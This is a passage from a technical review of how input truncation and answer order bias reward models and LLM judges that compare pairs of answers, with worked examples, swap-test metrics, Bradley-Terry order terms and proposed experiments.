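On the development pairs, the classifier does better than always guessing the most common label only on overall quality, and only by one pair. The two sets of test scores cannot come from the same predictions. If the classifier always predicts A for naturalness, its accuracy equals the share of pairs that people labeled A, which is fixed for a given test set. The organizers also write that the team fine-tuned the model on the development pairs, but the team's paper describes training only on UltraFeedback.

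The development figures are also inconsistent. An accuracy of 57.6% on overall quality means the classifier got 57 pairs right. It predicted "both good" for 61 pairs, but annotators gave only 13 pairs that label on this criterion, so at most 13 of those predictions can be right. Even if the classifier got the other 38 pairs right, the total would be 51. The counts of A and B may therefore come from a different training run than the reported accuracy.

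### Other explanations for the Oslo results

The classifier always predicted A for naturalness, but this can be explained without truncation. Every training label for that criterion was A, so the classifier would have learned to answer A even if it could read all of B.

On the other criteria, 36 predictions against 28 is a small difference. If each prediction were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 64 predictions come from at most 38 pairs, and a single pair can contribute up to four predictions.

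The annotators favored A more strongly than the classifier did. On the same four criteria in the development pairs, they gave 84 labels to A and 43 to B. A therefore received 66% of the labels that named a winner, compared with 56% for the classifier. A classifier that predicted the annotators' labels perfectly would have chosen A more often than this one did, whether or not its inputs were truncated.

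Andresen and colleagues attribute the annotators' tendency to choose A to chance in the ordering of the answers, but the tendency persists in PRIMEAPE, a larger dataset that includes the shared task's data. Mikhailov and colleagues found that annotators in PRIMEAPE chose A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. If the order was random, the annotators themselves may have favored the answer labeled A.

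The training labels for overall quality were also more often A than B (44.3% to 30.1%), while those for relevance were almost balanced (30.7% A and 31.9% B). Extra predictions of A on relevance would therefore be better evidence that truncation was the cause than those on overall quality, but the paper does not break the 36 and 28 down by criterion.

The test results don't suggest a strong bias toward A either. About 14% of PRIMEAPE's judgments of overall quality are ties, so a system that always answered A would be right in roughly half of all pairs. The classifier scored 24.7% or 10.1%, depending on the source. If it had chosen A in most pairs, it should have scored much higher, unless the English test pairs differ greatly from the full benchmark. It could still have chosen A more often than B when it didn't predict a tie.

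Andresen and colleagues do not report running the classifier with the two answers swapped, so their results do not show whether it favored the first position. Showing that truncation caused any such preference would require both swapping the answers and changing what gets cut.

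## What does truncation do to models that score each answer separately?

With separate scoring, each answer starts right after the prompt in its own input, so both have the same room. With a limit of L tokens, s special tokens, a prompt of p tokens and an answer of n tokens, right truncation gives

tokens of the answer left = max(0, min(n, L − s − p)).

The formula does not include the other answer, so swapping the two answers changes neither text. In the Oslo example, a BERT-style input with three special tokens has room for 484 answer tokens, so each answer (325 and 349 tokens) fits in its own input.

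Longer answers can still lose text. If one answer has 300 tokens and the other 700, the longer one loses 216 tokens, or 31%, whichever comes first. It may also lose its end token. The score often jumped at that token even in the reward models that Nikulkov trained to give meaningful scores throughout an answer. Truncation can therefore raise or lower the longer answer's score, but it favors answer A only if A tends to be the shorter or the longer one.

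A long prompt leaves less room for each answer. If the prompt fills the window, truncation removes both answers entirely, so the two inputs are identical and get the same score.

### Conversations that differ only at the end

Truncation can easily remove the difference between the two answers in HH-RLHF. Each pair in that dataset is two copies of a conversation that differ only in the chatbot's final reply. If software treats the conversation as one text and cuts it from the end, it starts by removing that reply.

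Kirin found this problem in an earlier version of the same study. The study tests whether a probe, a small classifier, can pick the preferred reply from the internal states of a language model called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The main probe is linear. If h(A) and h(B) are the lists of numbers that represent the two conversations, and w is a list of learned weights, the probe computes

w · (h(A) − h(B)) = w · h(A) − w · h(B).

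The left side looks like a comparison, but the right side shows that it amounts to scoring each conversation separately and subtracting.

With right truncation at 384 tokens, the two inputs were identical in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs (8.1%). In 615 of these pairs, the replies differed only after the limit. The other 34 had identical replies even before truncation. The probe's score was exactly zero for all 649 pairs. The earlier version counted a pair as correct only if the score was positive, so it counted every tie as an error.

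Accuracy under that rule was 56.5%. Giving each tie half credit, the average result of a coin toss, raises it to 60.6%. On the 7,351 pairs with different inputs, the probe was right 61.5% of the time.

The rise from 56.5% to 60.6% comes from correcting how ties were counted, not from reading more text. Kirin also tried left truncation, which keeps the replies and removes the beginning of long conversations. This left only the 34 pairs with the same text identical, but accuracy was again 60.6%. If the probe had done as well on the 615 restored pairs as on the others, accuracy would have risen by about 0.9 points. That is slightly less than the margin of error, so a gain that size could easily have gone undetected.

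Counting only identical pairs underestimates the loss, because a pair whose replies start at token 380 is not counted even though the probe sees only about four tokens of each reply.

Kirin's other evaluator, the one that developed an order offset, also reads each reply in a separate input. In its test set of 8,552 pairs, raising the limit from 768 to 1,024 tokens reduced the number of pairs that were identical after truncation from 125 to 68. Leaving out those 68 pairs changed its accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

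Comparing the truncated inputs is a safer way to find such pairs than looking for scores of zero. Kirin's ties were exact because the model processed both members of a pair in the same batch. In different batches, small rounding differences could turn a tie into an arbitrary win. When Kirin repeated an evaluator run with the same settings, 311 pairs changed winner, most of them with scores close to zero. Rounding is a plausible cause, but Kirin did not test it.

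Identical pairs are also useless for training. Their margin is zero whatever the model's weights are, so no change to the weights can reduce the loss on them.

### An audit with only one identical pair

EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a model card from 2026, describes a model with 184 million parameters that scores each answer separately. Its developer trained it on UltraFeedback with a limit of 512 tokens and dropped every pair whose two inputs became identical after truncation. This removed 1 of the 62,688 pairs in the training and test data.

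In 776 of the 1,988 test pairs (39%), at least one answer together with its prompt exceeded 512 tokens and lost text. Almost none of these pairs lost everything that distinguished the two answers.

The developer also tested the model with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 0.7026 at 512 tokens and 0.7046 at 1,024, a net gain of four pairs out of 1,987. The longer limit could only affect pairs with an input over 512 tokens, and four pairs are about 0.5% of those. The extra text made almost no difference, but this model had never seen inputs that long in training, and one trained on longer inputs might use them better. An attempt to train at 1,024 tokens crashed after eight and a half hours, before it had saved anything.

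An audit found that some of the project's code, including the code that scored live answers, used a default limit of 1,024 tokens, although the model was trained with a limit of 512. An unmodified BERT would have stopped with an error on longer inputs, but DeBERTa's relative positions let it run without one.

Much of the difference between 649 identical pairs in 8,000 and 1 in 62,688 comes from the format of the data. HH-RLHF pairs can share hundreds of tokens of conversation before they differ, while the two answers to the same prompt in an UltraFeedback pair usually differ from the first sentence.

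EvalForge also passes the prompt and the answer to the tokenizer as two separate texts and uses the default longest-first truncation. If the prompt has 600 tokens and the answer has 200, the tokenizer cuts the prompt to 309 tokens and keeps the whole answer. If the two were joined into a single string, the prompt would fill the entire window and none of the answer would remain. With separate texts, an answer always keeps at least 254 tokens, or all of them if it is shorter. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore produce identical inputs only if the parts left after truncation are the same.

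The difference in limits explains much less. At 768 tokens, well above EvalForge's limit, about 1.5% of Kirin's test pairs were still identical, hundreds of times EvalForge's rate. Some of those pairs were probably identical before truncation, but such pairs made up only 0.4% of the other set of 8,000.

Both sources are small projects by a single author. Kirin studied one family of models on one dataset. EvalForge's model does well only on data like its own. It averaged 25.3% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which reward models pick the best of several answers, and guessing would give about the same score. According to the model card, it also favors longer and more elaborate answers whether or not they are correct. A model that relies on elaborate style may need only the first few hundred tokens to recognize it, so a better reward model could lose more from truncation.

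### How much does the beginning of an answer reveal?

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues argue that the beginning of each answer is often enough to train a reward model. They cut both answers in each training pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and trained a separate reward model on each version. All the models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The table gives their scores on RewardBench, in percent. Qi and colleagues added SHP, a dataset of answers written by people, to check that the result did not depend on answers written by language models.

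| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Models trained on half of each answer matched or beat models trained on full answers on three datasets and came within a point of them on UltraFeedback. With 40%, the UltraFeedback model was two points worse. Below 40%, all of the models lost accuracy.

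The total scores hide large changes in individual categories. When the Skywork model was trained on 40% of each answer, its score on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while its score on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The RLHFlow model's gain at 50% also came from reasoning, where its score rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. It is hard to see why training on half of each answer would improve reasoning scores so much more than training on whole answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise from the data. When category scores change this much, a half-point difference in the total means very little.

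The larger limitation is that these experiments truncated the training answers but not the RewardBench answers. They show that a model can learn what people prefer from the first half of each answer. They don't show how well a model can judge answers when it sees only part of them, which is what a developer whose inputs exceed the limit needs to know.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that. They scored each answer by the ratio of its probability under a language model trained on preferences to its probability under an earlier version of that model. Scores computed from only the beginning of each answer agreed fairly well with the preference labels, but agreement improved as they included more of the answer, so the later text did contain useful information.

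Nikulkov's results give a better idea of how much truncation matters. Ordinary reward models rank answers almost at random if their scores are read halfway through the answer. Nikulkov taught models to predict the final score early by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the difference between the score at each token and the final score. The table shows the share of pairs these models ranked correctly when trained and tested on the same dataset.

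| Dataset | Ordinary model, first half | Retrained model, first half | Retrained model, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53.3% | 66.1% | 72.5% |
| Skywork | 53.4% | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 52.6% | 76.1% | 81.9% |

On these datasets, a suitably trained model loses about 6 to 8 points without the second half of both answers, but keeps between 72% and 82% of its advantage over guessing. The first half clearly holds most of the signal, but an ordinary model's score after reading only that half does not reflect it.

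One reason may be the missing end token. Because these models use causal attention, reading the score halfway through is the same as cutting the answer there without adding an end token. Models that receive a fragment as a complete answer seem to do better. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored partial answers to 50 HH-RLHF prompts with a DeBERTa reward model. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third, when the answer may have been nearly complete. *InCo-DPO* found a similar correlation of 0.81. Both papers compare a model's early scores with its own final scores, so the correlations show that the score settles early but not that it is right.

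These experiments also differ from a real length limit because cutting every answer to 40% preserves relative length. Answers of 600 and 300 tokens become 240 and 120, so a model can still detect which was longer. A limit that leaves 250 tokens of each answer would make both the same length. If people preferred longer answers in the data, that limit removes a clue to their preferences that proportional truncation keeps.

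### When the mistake comes late

In most pairs in these datasets, the two answers differ throughout. A careless answer is often careless from the beginning, so its first half is a good guide to the rest. But when an answer is good except for one false statement near the end, its first half shows no sign of the error.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested this case directly, though without truncation. They chose 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer that were identical except for one inserted passage, which was factually wrong or harmful in one copy and correct or harmless in the other. They varied where the passage was inserted, which gave them 7,200 pairs.

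They tried these pairs on a classifier that scores answers separately, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and on GPT-4o as a prompted judge. Answer length made little difference to the classifier's performance, but the classifier was better at catching errors near the end than near the beginning. GPT-4o did worse on longer answers, and worst when the error was in the middle.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier attends mainly to the end because its training pairs begin with the same prompt and differ only later. Such models also take their score from the last token, which could contribute. Either way, right truncation would remove the part of the answer where this classifier was best at finding mistakes.

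The design of these pairs also makes it possible to calculate the most that any separate scorer could achieve after truncation. If the error lies beyond the cut, the two inputs are identical and the result is a tie, as in Kirin's data. Let v be the visible share, and suppose errors are equally likely to occur anywhere. A perfect model gets the share v right and earns half credit on the rest, so

highest possible accuracy = v + (1 − v)/2 = (1 + v)/2.

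The maximum accuracy is 70% when 40% of each answer is visible, and 53% when the model sees 512 tokens of an 8,000-token answer. No training method can raise this limit, because the truncated inputs contain no evidence of errors that come after the cutoff. In most of Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on 40% of each answer worked about as well as training on full answers, but judging from 40% of each answer would miss 60% of the errors in these pairs.

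How often this matters depends on the answers. A chatbot's reply to a simple question may show its quality in the first sentence, but a proof or a computer program can fail on its last line. Huang and colleagues tested only one classifier and inserted the errors themselves, so the exact pattern may differ for other models and for naturally occurring errors.

A model trained on short answers can cope with longer ones if it receives them whole. Huang and colleagues sorted 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained models on each group. The classifiers did about equally well on the long test answers whichever group they were trained on, while the models that write out their verdicts tended to do better after training on longer answers. The classifier result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that training on partial answers need not hurt performance on full ones.

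Ties can also distort results when nothing is truncated. In the main part of the benchmark, most tasks ask for the best of four answers. GPT-4o was right 60.9% of the time when it saw all the answers together, but only 41.1% when it scored them one at a time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 73.6% and 40.8%. Prompted judges often give several answers the same score, and Huang and colleagues counted a task as wrong if any worse answer tied with the best one. Giving half credit for ties, or using a similar rule, would have narrowed the gap. Classifiers are much less affected because their finely graded scores rarely tie.

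### When the prompt contains a long document

In some tasks, most of the text is in the prompt, such as an article that both answers summarize. Right truncation of a single string would remove the answers first, just as it removes the last replies in HH-RLHF.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGenAlign*, tested eight reward models on answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarizing news articles. The models averaged 73% to 78% on these tasks, compared with 89% to 94% on RewardBench. A new reward model, trained on 33,000 pairs from the same tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens, reached 85.9%.

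Length is only one possible reason for the gap. The tasks also require a model to check each answer against its source, which models rarely learn from ordinary chat data. The new model also had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 labeled both the new model's training pairs and the test pairs.

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, used much longer contexts, of up to 128,000 tokens. Two reward models that score answers separately improved by only about 2 points with additional training on long contexts. Tang and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the models' high initial accuracy and partly to the modest amount of long training data.

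Judges that compared the answers in one input had more trouble. One of them, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, fell from 65.4% at 4,000 tokens to 0.8% at 128,000, four times the length its base model was built for. Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero means the model hardly ever produced a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often ignored the required output format. After more training, the same model reached 73.9% at 128,000 tokens.

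## How is position bias measured, and how can truncation be tested as its cause?

The standard measurement is the swap test. A researcher gives the model each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and checks whether the model picks the same answer both times.

### Counting verdicts

Suppose two judges each compare the same 200 pairs in both orders and must always name a winner. The numbers are invented.

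| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same text wins in both orders | 130 | 130 |
| First place wins in both orders | 56 | 35 |
| Second place wins in both orders | 14 | 35 |
| Position consistency | 65% | 65% |
| Rate at which the first answer wins | 60.5% | 50% |

Position consistency is 130/200 (65%) for both judges. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) instead uses the conflict rate, which would be 35% here.

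A text that wins in both orders wins once from each place, so only the inconsistent pairs can tilt the total. With N pairs, F of them won twice by the first place and S won twice by the second,

rate at which the first answer wins = ½ + (F − S)/(2N).

Judge 1 favors the first position in 80% of its inconsistent pairs. Judge 2 is inconsistent just as often but favors neither position overall. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists a separate measure, preference fairness, for how much a judge favors one position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports each judge's consistency and its bias toward each position.

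Two of the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested differ in the same way. Qwen3-32B kept 68.1% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and Llama 3.3-70B kept 70.9%. Qwen chose whichever answer came first both times in 4.9% of cases and whichever came second in 5.7%. For Llama, the figures were 14.5% and 1.5%.

These judges could also declare a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls a judge inconsistent whenever its second verdict is not the exact inverse of its first, so a change from a tie to a winner counts as inconsistent. Mikhailov and colleagues also average all verdicts, with +1 for choosing the answer shown first, −1 for choosing the one shown second and 0 for a tie. Qwen scored −0.01 and Llama +0.19. Only 0.13 of Llama's score comes from pairs in which it chose the same position in both orders. The rest comes from pairs in which it chose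 the first answer in one order and declared a tie in the other.

A verdict can change for reasons unrelated to order. If a judge picks a certain text 80% of the time, whatever the order, two independent runs agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Running the same input twice without swapping the answers shows how much of the inconsistency is this kind of noise. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this measure repetition stability in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Noise favors neither position, so it lowers consistency without creating a difference between F and S.

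A sign test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. If each of Judge 1's 70 inconsistent pairs were a coin toss, a split as uneven as 56 to 14 would occur less than once in 100,000 times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applied a sign test to 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer in 21 of them (p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini in 17 (p = 0.458). With only 29 questions, a preference for the first answer must appear in at least 21 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result for GPT-4.1-mini is weak evidence that it has no bias.

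A judge's consistency also depends on the pairs it compares. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* found that swapping the two answers changed GPT-4's verdict more often when its scores for them were close. A judge can therefore look more consistent on one dataset than on another because the paired answers differ more in quality.

### Separating content from order

When a model returns a numerical margin, the swap test can show how strongly order affects each pair. As before, s(u, v) is the margin in favor of text u when u comes first and v second. Each margin has a content part c, which changes sign when the texts are swapped, and an order part o, which stays the same:

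s(u, v) = c + o
s(v, u) = −c + o

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives the content part. Adding the lines and halving gives the order part:

c = ½[s(u, v) − s(v, u)]
o = ½[s(u, v) + s(v, u)]

In the sky example, the margins of 1.0 and 0.2 give a content part of 0.4 in favor of the scattering answer and an order part of 0.6 in favor of the first position. The same answer wins in both orders only if the content part is larger than the order part in absolute value.

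The order offset is the average of o over all pairs. It can be zero even when order matters a great deal, for example if o is +0.6 in half of the pairs and −0.6 in the rest. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the size of order effects regardless of direction, using the mean absolute and mean squared differences between the judgments from the two orders. The squared measure gives more weight to large changes. In that paper, having the judge skip its written reasoning always lowered the squared measure, even where it raised the absolute one, so extreme reversals became rarer.

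### How an order offset produced 94.9% accuracy

An order offset badly distorted the results of Kirin's evaluator, the small model that reads each reply in a separate input. The evaluator chose the preferred reply in 94.9% of 8,552 test pairs when that reply was always first, but in only 19.2% when it was second. Its accuracy was 64.7% when measured using only the content part, which combines the two orders.

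The rest of the swap table follows from these results and the 75.8% of pairs in which the reply shown first won in both orders. The preferred reply won in both orders in about 19.1% of pairs, the other reply in 5.0%, and whichever reply was shown second in 0.1%. So when the same reply won both times, it was the preferred one in 79% of cases. When the same position won both times, the verdicts alone do not show which reply the evaluator favored, but the content part was still right about 60% of the time.

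Randomizing the order of the replies would not have solved the problem, because the offset would still have determined the choice in most pairs. Accuracy would have been 57.1%, the average of the two fixed-order results.

The earlier version of the study included a swap check on 100 pairs. The scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, which Kirin took as a sign that the evaluator was behaving well. But adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation. If o is the same for all pairs, then s(v, u) = 2o − s(u, v), and the correlation is exactly −1 however large o is.

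Three pairs might have content parts of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, and all have an order part of 1.26, the evaluator's actual offset. Their scores would be 1.76, 1.36 and 0.86 in one order and 0.76, 1.16 and 1.66 in the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −1, even though the first reply wins all six comparisons. The correlation can reveal an order effect that varies from pair to pair, but finding one that all pairs share requires the average score.

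Because of the offset, Kirin had also drawn a false conclusion about training. With the preferred reply first, accuracy rose from 83.0% after one pass through the data to 94.9% after two, then fell to 63.0% after five. Kirin had attributed the peak to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the two orders were combined, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3% and there was no peak.

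The way researchers select data can also fix the position of the preferred answer. For its code-completion test, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* kept only cases in which a programmer accepted the second of two suggestions, to exclude people who accept the first without really looking at the other. The preferred answer is therefore always second. If a test shows these pairs only in that order, a bias toward the second answer will raise a judge's measured accuracy, and a bias toward the first will lower it.

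### An order term in the Bradley-Terry model

Chatbot rankings combine comparisons between many models, and not every pair appears in both orders. The order effect can then be a term in the Bradley-Terry formula. If model i's answer comes first and model j's second,

logit P(first wins) = β_i − β_j + γ,

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the inverse of the sigmoid, β_i and β_j are the strengths of the two models, and γ is the advantage of the first place. If the models are equally strong and γ is 0.5, the first answer wins 62% of the time. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace this form to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977 and give each judge its own γ.

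A fitted parameter measures the strength of a position bias, but the split of inconsistent pairs between first and second place does not. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position parameter for several judges, with negative values favoring the second place. When the same place won both times, it was the second in 91.0% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 99.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those shares are similar, but the parameter was −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude. The shares leave out how often the same place won both times, which was in 300 pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 795 for Claude.

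Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated γ at −0.165 for GPT-4's verdicts in MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots. At that value, the first of two equally good answers would win about 46% of the time. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because the estimate lies halfway between −0.253 and −0.076. Even a small γ can affect a ranking if some models appear more often in one position than the other. In these data, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b the reverse. Without γ in the formula, the advantage of appearing second would be counted as part of claude-v1's strength.

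The comparisons must also make it possible to separate γ from the models' strengths. If a new model always comes first against older ones, a high win rate could come from its strength or from an advantage of the first position, and more data of the same kind will not show which. If comparisons link all the models, showing one pair in both orders is enough, because the two log-odds for the first answer add up to 2γ.

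Cai and colleagues prove that a loop of comparisons can also be enough to estimate the position bias γ. Suppose the first answer's log-odds of winning are 0.9 when X precedes Y, 0.8 when Y precedes Z and 1.2 when X precedes Z. The first two sum to β_X − β_Z + 2γ, and the third is β_X − β_Z + γ, so γ must be 0.5. This calculation assumes that differences in strength add up along the loop, so the estimate will be wrong if the judge's preferences are circular. Showing each pair in both orders avoids this problem.

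Averaging the win probabilities from the two orders does not remove the order effect γ. If β_i − β_j is 1 and γ is 2, model i wins 95% of the time when its answer comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, but without an order effect model i would win 73% of the time.

To look for an effect of truncation, a researcher can add a term for missing text. Let m_A and m_B be the missing shares of the two answers, each equal to 1 minus the visible share:

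logit P(first wins) = β_i − β_j + γ + δ(m_B − m_A)

If δ is positive, missing text counts against an answer. In the Oslo example, A is complete and B is missing 55% of its tokens. If the models are equally strong, γ = 0, and δ = 2, then the log-odds of A winning are 1.1, so A wins 75% of the time.

A positive δ in existing data does not prove that truncation caused the verdicts. Under right truncation, m_B depends on the lengths of the prompt and both answers, so δ can also reflect other effects of length. Katoch and colleagues include answer length in their model and find that longer answers do better, and a model with δ would need the same control. If every comparison lost the same share of B and none of A, δ could not be distinguished from γ. Experiments that change which text is cut give better evidence.

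### Testing truncation as the cause

Before any experiment, the researcher should count how many inputs lose text in each order. If none do, truncation cannot explain the bias. Order effects are also common without truncation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested on multiple-choice questions, where the options are usually short. One, a DeBERTa model, strongly favored the last option. If a model like that compared two long answers, its preference for the last answer could hide a penalty for the text missing from B.

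If many inputs do lose text, four comparisons can help separate the possible causes of position bias. The table shows the expected result of each if the bias comes only from missing text that counts against B, and if it comes only from a fixed preference for the first answer.

| Comparison | Missing text counts against B | Fixed lean toward A |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fit and pairs that do not | Only pairs that do not fit favor A | Both groups favor A |
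| Same pairs with a longer limit | The lean toward A disappears | The lean stays |
| Filler that pushes part of B out | A lean toward A appears | The lean does not change |
| Cutting A instead of B | The lean turns toward B | The lean toward A stays |

If both causes are present, the position bias should change but not disappear. If accuracy falls and the bias stays the same, the model is losing information but not rating B lower for the missing text.

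#### Pairs that fit and pairs that do not

This comparison needs no new model runs if swap-test results already exist. However, the groups contain different pairs, and longer answers may respond to harder questions or be closer in quality, either of which could lower consistency. The researcher should therefore compare the direction of the bias in each group and check whether the bias grows with the share of text cut off. Pairs just below and just above the length limit are the most alike, but those just above it lose little text, so detecting an effect there takes many pairs.

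*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* reports results separately for prompts that fit within the judge's token limit and prompts that did not. Atla Selene 1, a judge model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, chose the preferred code completion in 47.3% of cases that fit and 18.2% of those that did not. The preferred completion was always second, so the drop could come from a shift toward the first answer or from truncation that left the judge unable to give a usable verdict. On chat answers, the same judge's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 22.1%. If the preferred chat answers were first and second equally often, a lean toward the first answer alone would leave accuracy near 50%, so something else, perhaps unusable verdicts, must have lowered the scores. The paper does not report how many errors were choices of the first answer.

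#### A longer limit

Rerunning the same pairs with a longer input limit removes the differences between groups. Pairs that already fit serve as a control. Their inputs do not change, so their verdicts should stay the same apart from small rounding effects.

The longer inputs may themselves cause errors if the model's training data included nothing that long. Retraining at the new limit solves this but also changes the model. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) trained and tested a document-ranking model separately at six maximum lengths. It warns that a model trained on long inputs may do worse on shortened ones than a model trained on short inputs, which would exaggerate the benefit of the extra text.

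Andresen and colleagues changed both the model and the token limit when they tried Longformer, so even a full set of scores would not have isolated the effect of truncation. A cleaner test would keep the same BERT model and lower the limit. A researcher could take pairs that fit within 512 tokens and rerun them with a limit of 256, which introduces no unfamiliar token positions. If the model favors answer A only at 256, the lost text is the likely cause.

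#### Neutral filler

A researcher can add filler text to truncate B without changing the token limit. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens and the input has 429: 25 for the prompt, 200 for each answer, and four special tokens. If the researcher puts 200 tokens of neutral text before the prompt, right truncation leaves 83 tokens of B, or 42%. If the same text follows B, truncation cuts only the filler and both answers stay whole. Both versions fill the 512 tokens, so if the model favors A only when the filler comes first, that suggests the missing text is the cause. With a prompted judge, the request for a verdict must remain intact in both versions.

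The filler itself may affect the verdict, and the evidence is mixed. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added bland sentences such as "The sky is blue" to inputs and found little effect on performance, regardless of their position. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that irrelevant text lowered a model's score for the correct answer. The effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens and was similar when the text came after the question. These findings support comparing filler at the front with filler at the end, because at least 83 tokens of filler are visible in both versions and its effect should therefore be similar. Comparing filler with no filler would mix the effect of the filler with the effect of the missing text.

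The type of filler also affects accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked small language models to find a four-digit code in a long text. With up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, one model found the code at least 96% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler from the model's attention but kept the positions it took up, accuracy fell to about 50%. Filler statements that resembled the one containing the code lowered accuracy to between 11% and 21%. In a test with exam questions, 2,048 tokens of blank space did no harm, but 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%. Ordinary visible text that does not resemble an answer is therefore the safest filler.

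None of these three studies tested judges that compare two answers. Adding filler at the start of the input also moves both answers to later positions. Repeating the test with answers short enough to fit in the input with the filler would show whether that shift alone changes the verdict.

#### Cutting A instead of B

Left truncation cuts A before B, but it may also remove the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) shows how to test the removal of each part separately. The study deleted the question, the first half of a solution, or all of its steps, and measured how far the reward score moved from the original. It used the absolute change, which does not show whether the score rose or fell, so a test for bias toward A would need the signed change.

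A cleaner test keeps the prompt and removes the last half of either A or B. Doing this for every pair in both orders cancels out differences in quality. If o is the order offset for complete answers and d is the effect of losing half an answer, the average margin should be o + d when B is cut and o − d when A is cut. Suppose the results are 0.9 and −0.3. Half their sum gives o = 0.3, a mild lean toward the first place, and half their difference gives d = 0.6, so losing half an answer has twice the effect of position.

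This calculation assumes that losing text lowers an answer's score equally in either position. Running the complete pairs tests this, because their average margin should also be 0.3 if the assumption holds. If it is 0.8 instead, cutting B raises the margin by only 0.1 while cutting A lowers it by 1.1, so right truncation explains very little of the lean toward A.

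## How much position bias do judges show when both answers fit?

The best chat models of 2026 rarely change their verdict because of the order of the answers. Smaller models and models that give a verdict without writing anything first do so more often, and they do not all favor answer A. Most of the tests use ordinary chatbot replies or short summaries, which are far shorter than these judges' context windows, so truncation should not affect the results.

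### The first measurements

Two papers made position bias in prompted judges widely known in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* described it alongside biases toward longer answers and toward a model's own answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* showed how large it could be, using GPT-4 and ChatGPT to compare answers to 80 questions. The judges had to score each answer from 1 to 10 and then give an explanation. The prompt labeled the two respondents Assistant 1 and Assistant 2 and included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

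When the answers came from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, reversing their order changed GPT-4's result for 46.3% of the questions and ChatGPT's for 82.5%. GPT-4 favored the first answer, and ChatGPT favored the second. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

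### Chat models as judges in 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two older chat models with five from 2026. They used 439 pairs of answers from public datasets, on topics from coding to role play. They prompted each judge to compare the answers on six criteria, ignore their order, and write a short explanation before the verdict. They also sent every original prompt twice to measure changes due to chance.

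Lukassen and colleagues ran the same pairs on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Most are language models that a company has retrained for this purpose. They read both answers in one input and return a number, so they are the current models most similar to trained classifiers such as PairRanker. The table shows all seven chat models and four of the typed decision models. The last column gives two values because the researchers measured the better and the worse answer of each pair separately.

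| Judge | Verdicts that change when the answers swap | Verdicts that change on a plain repeat | Change in an answer's win rate when it moves to second place (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | −42 and −36 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | −22 and −23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 0 and −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 0 and +1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | −2 and 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | −6 and −8 |
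| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | −2 and +1 |
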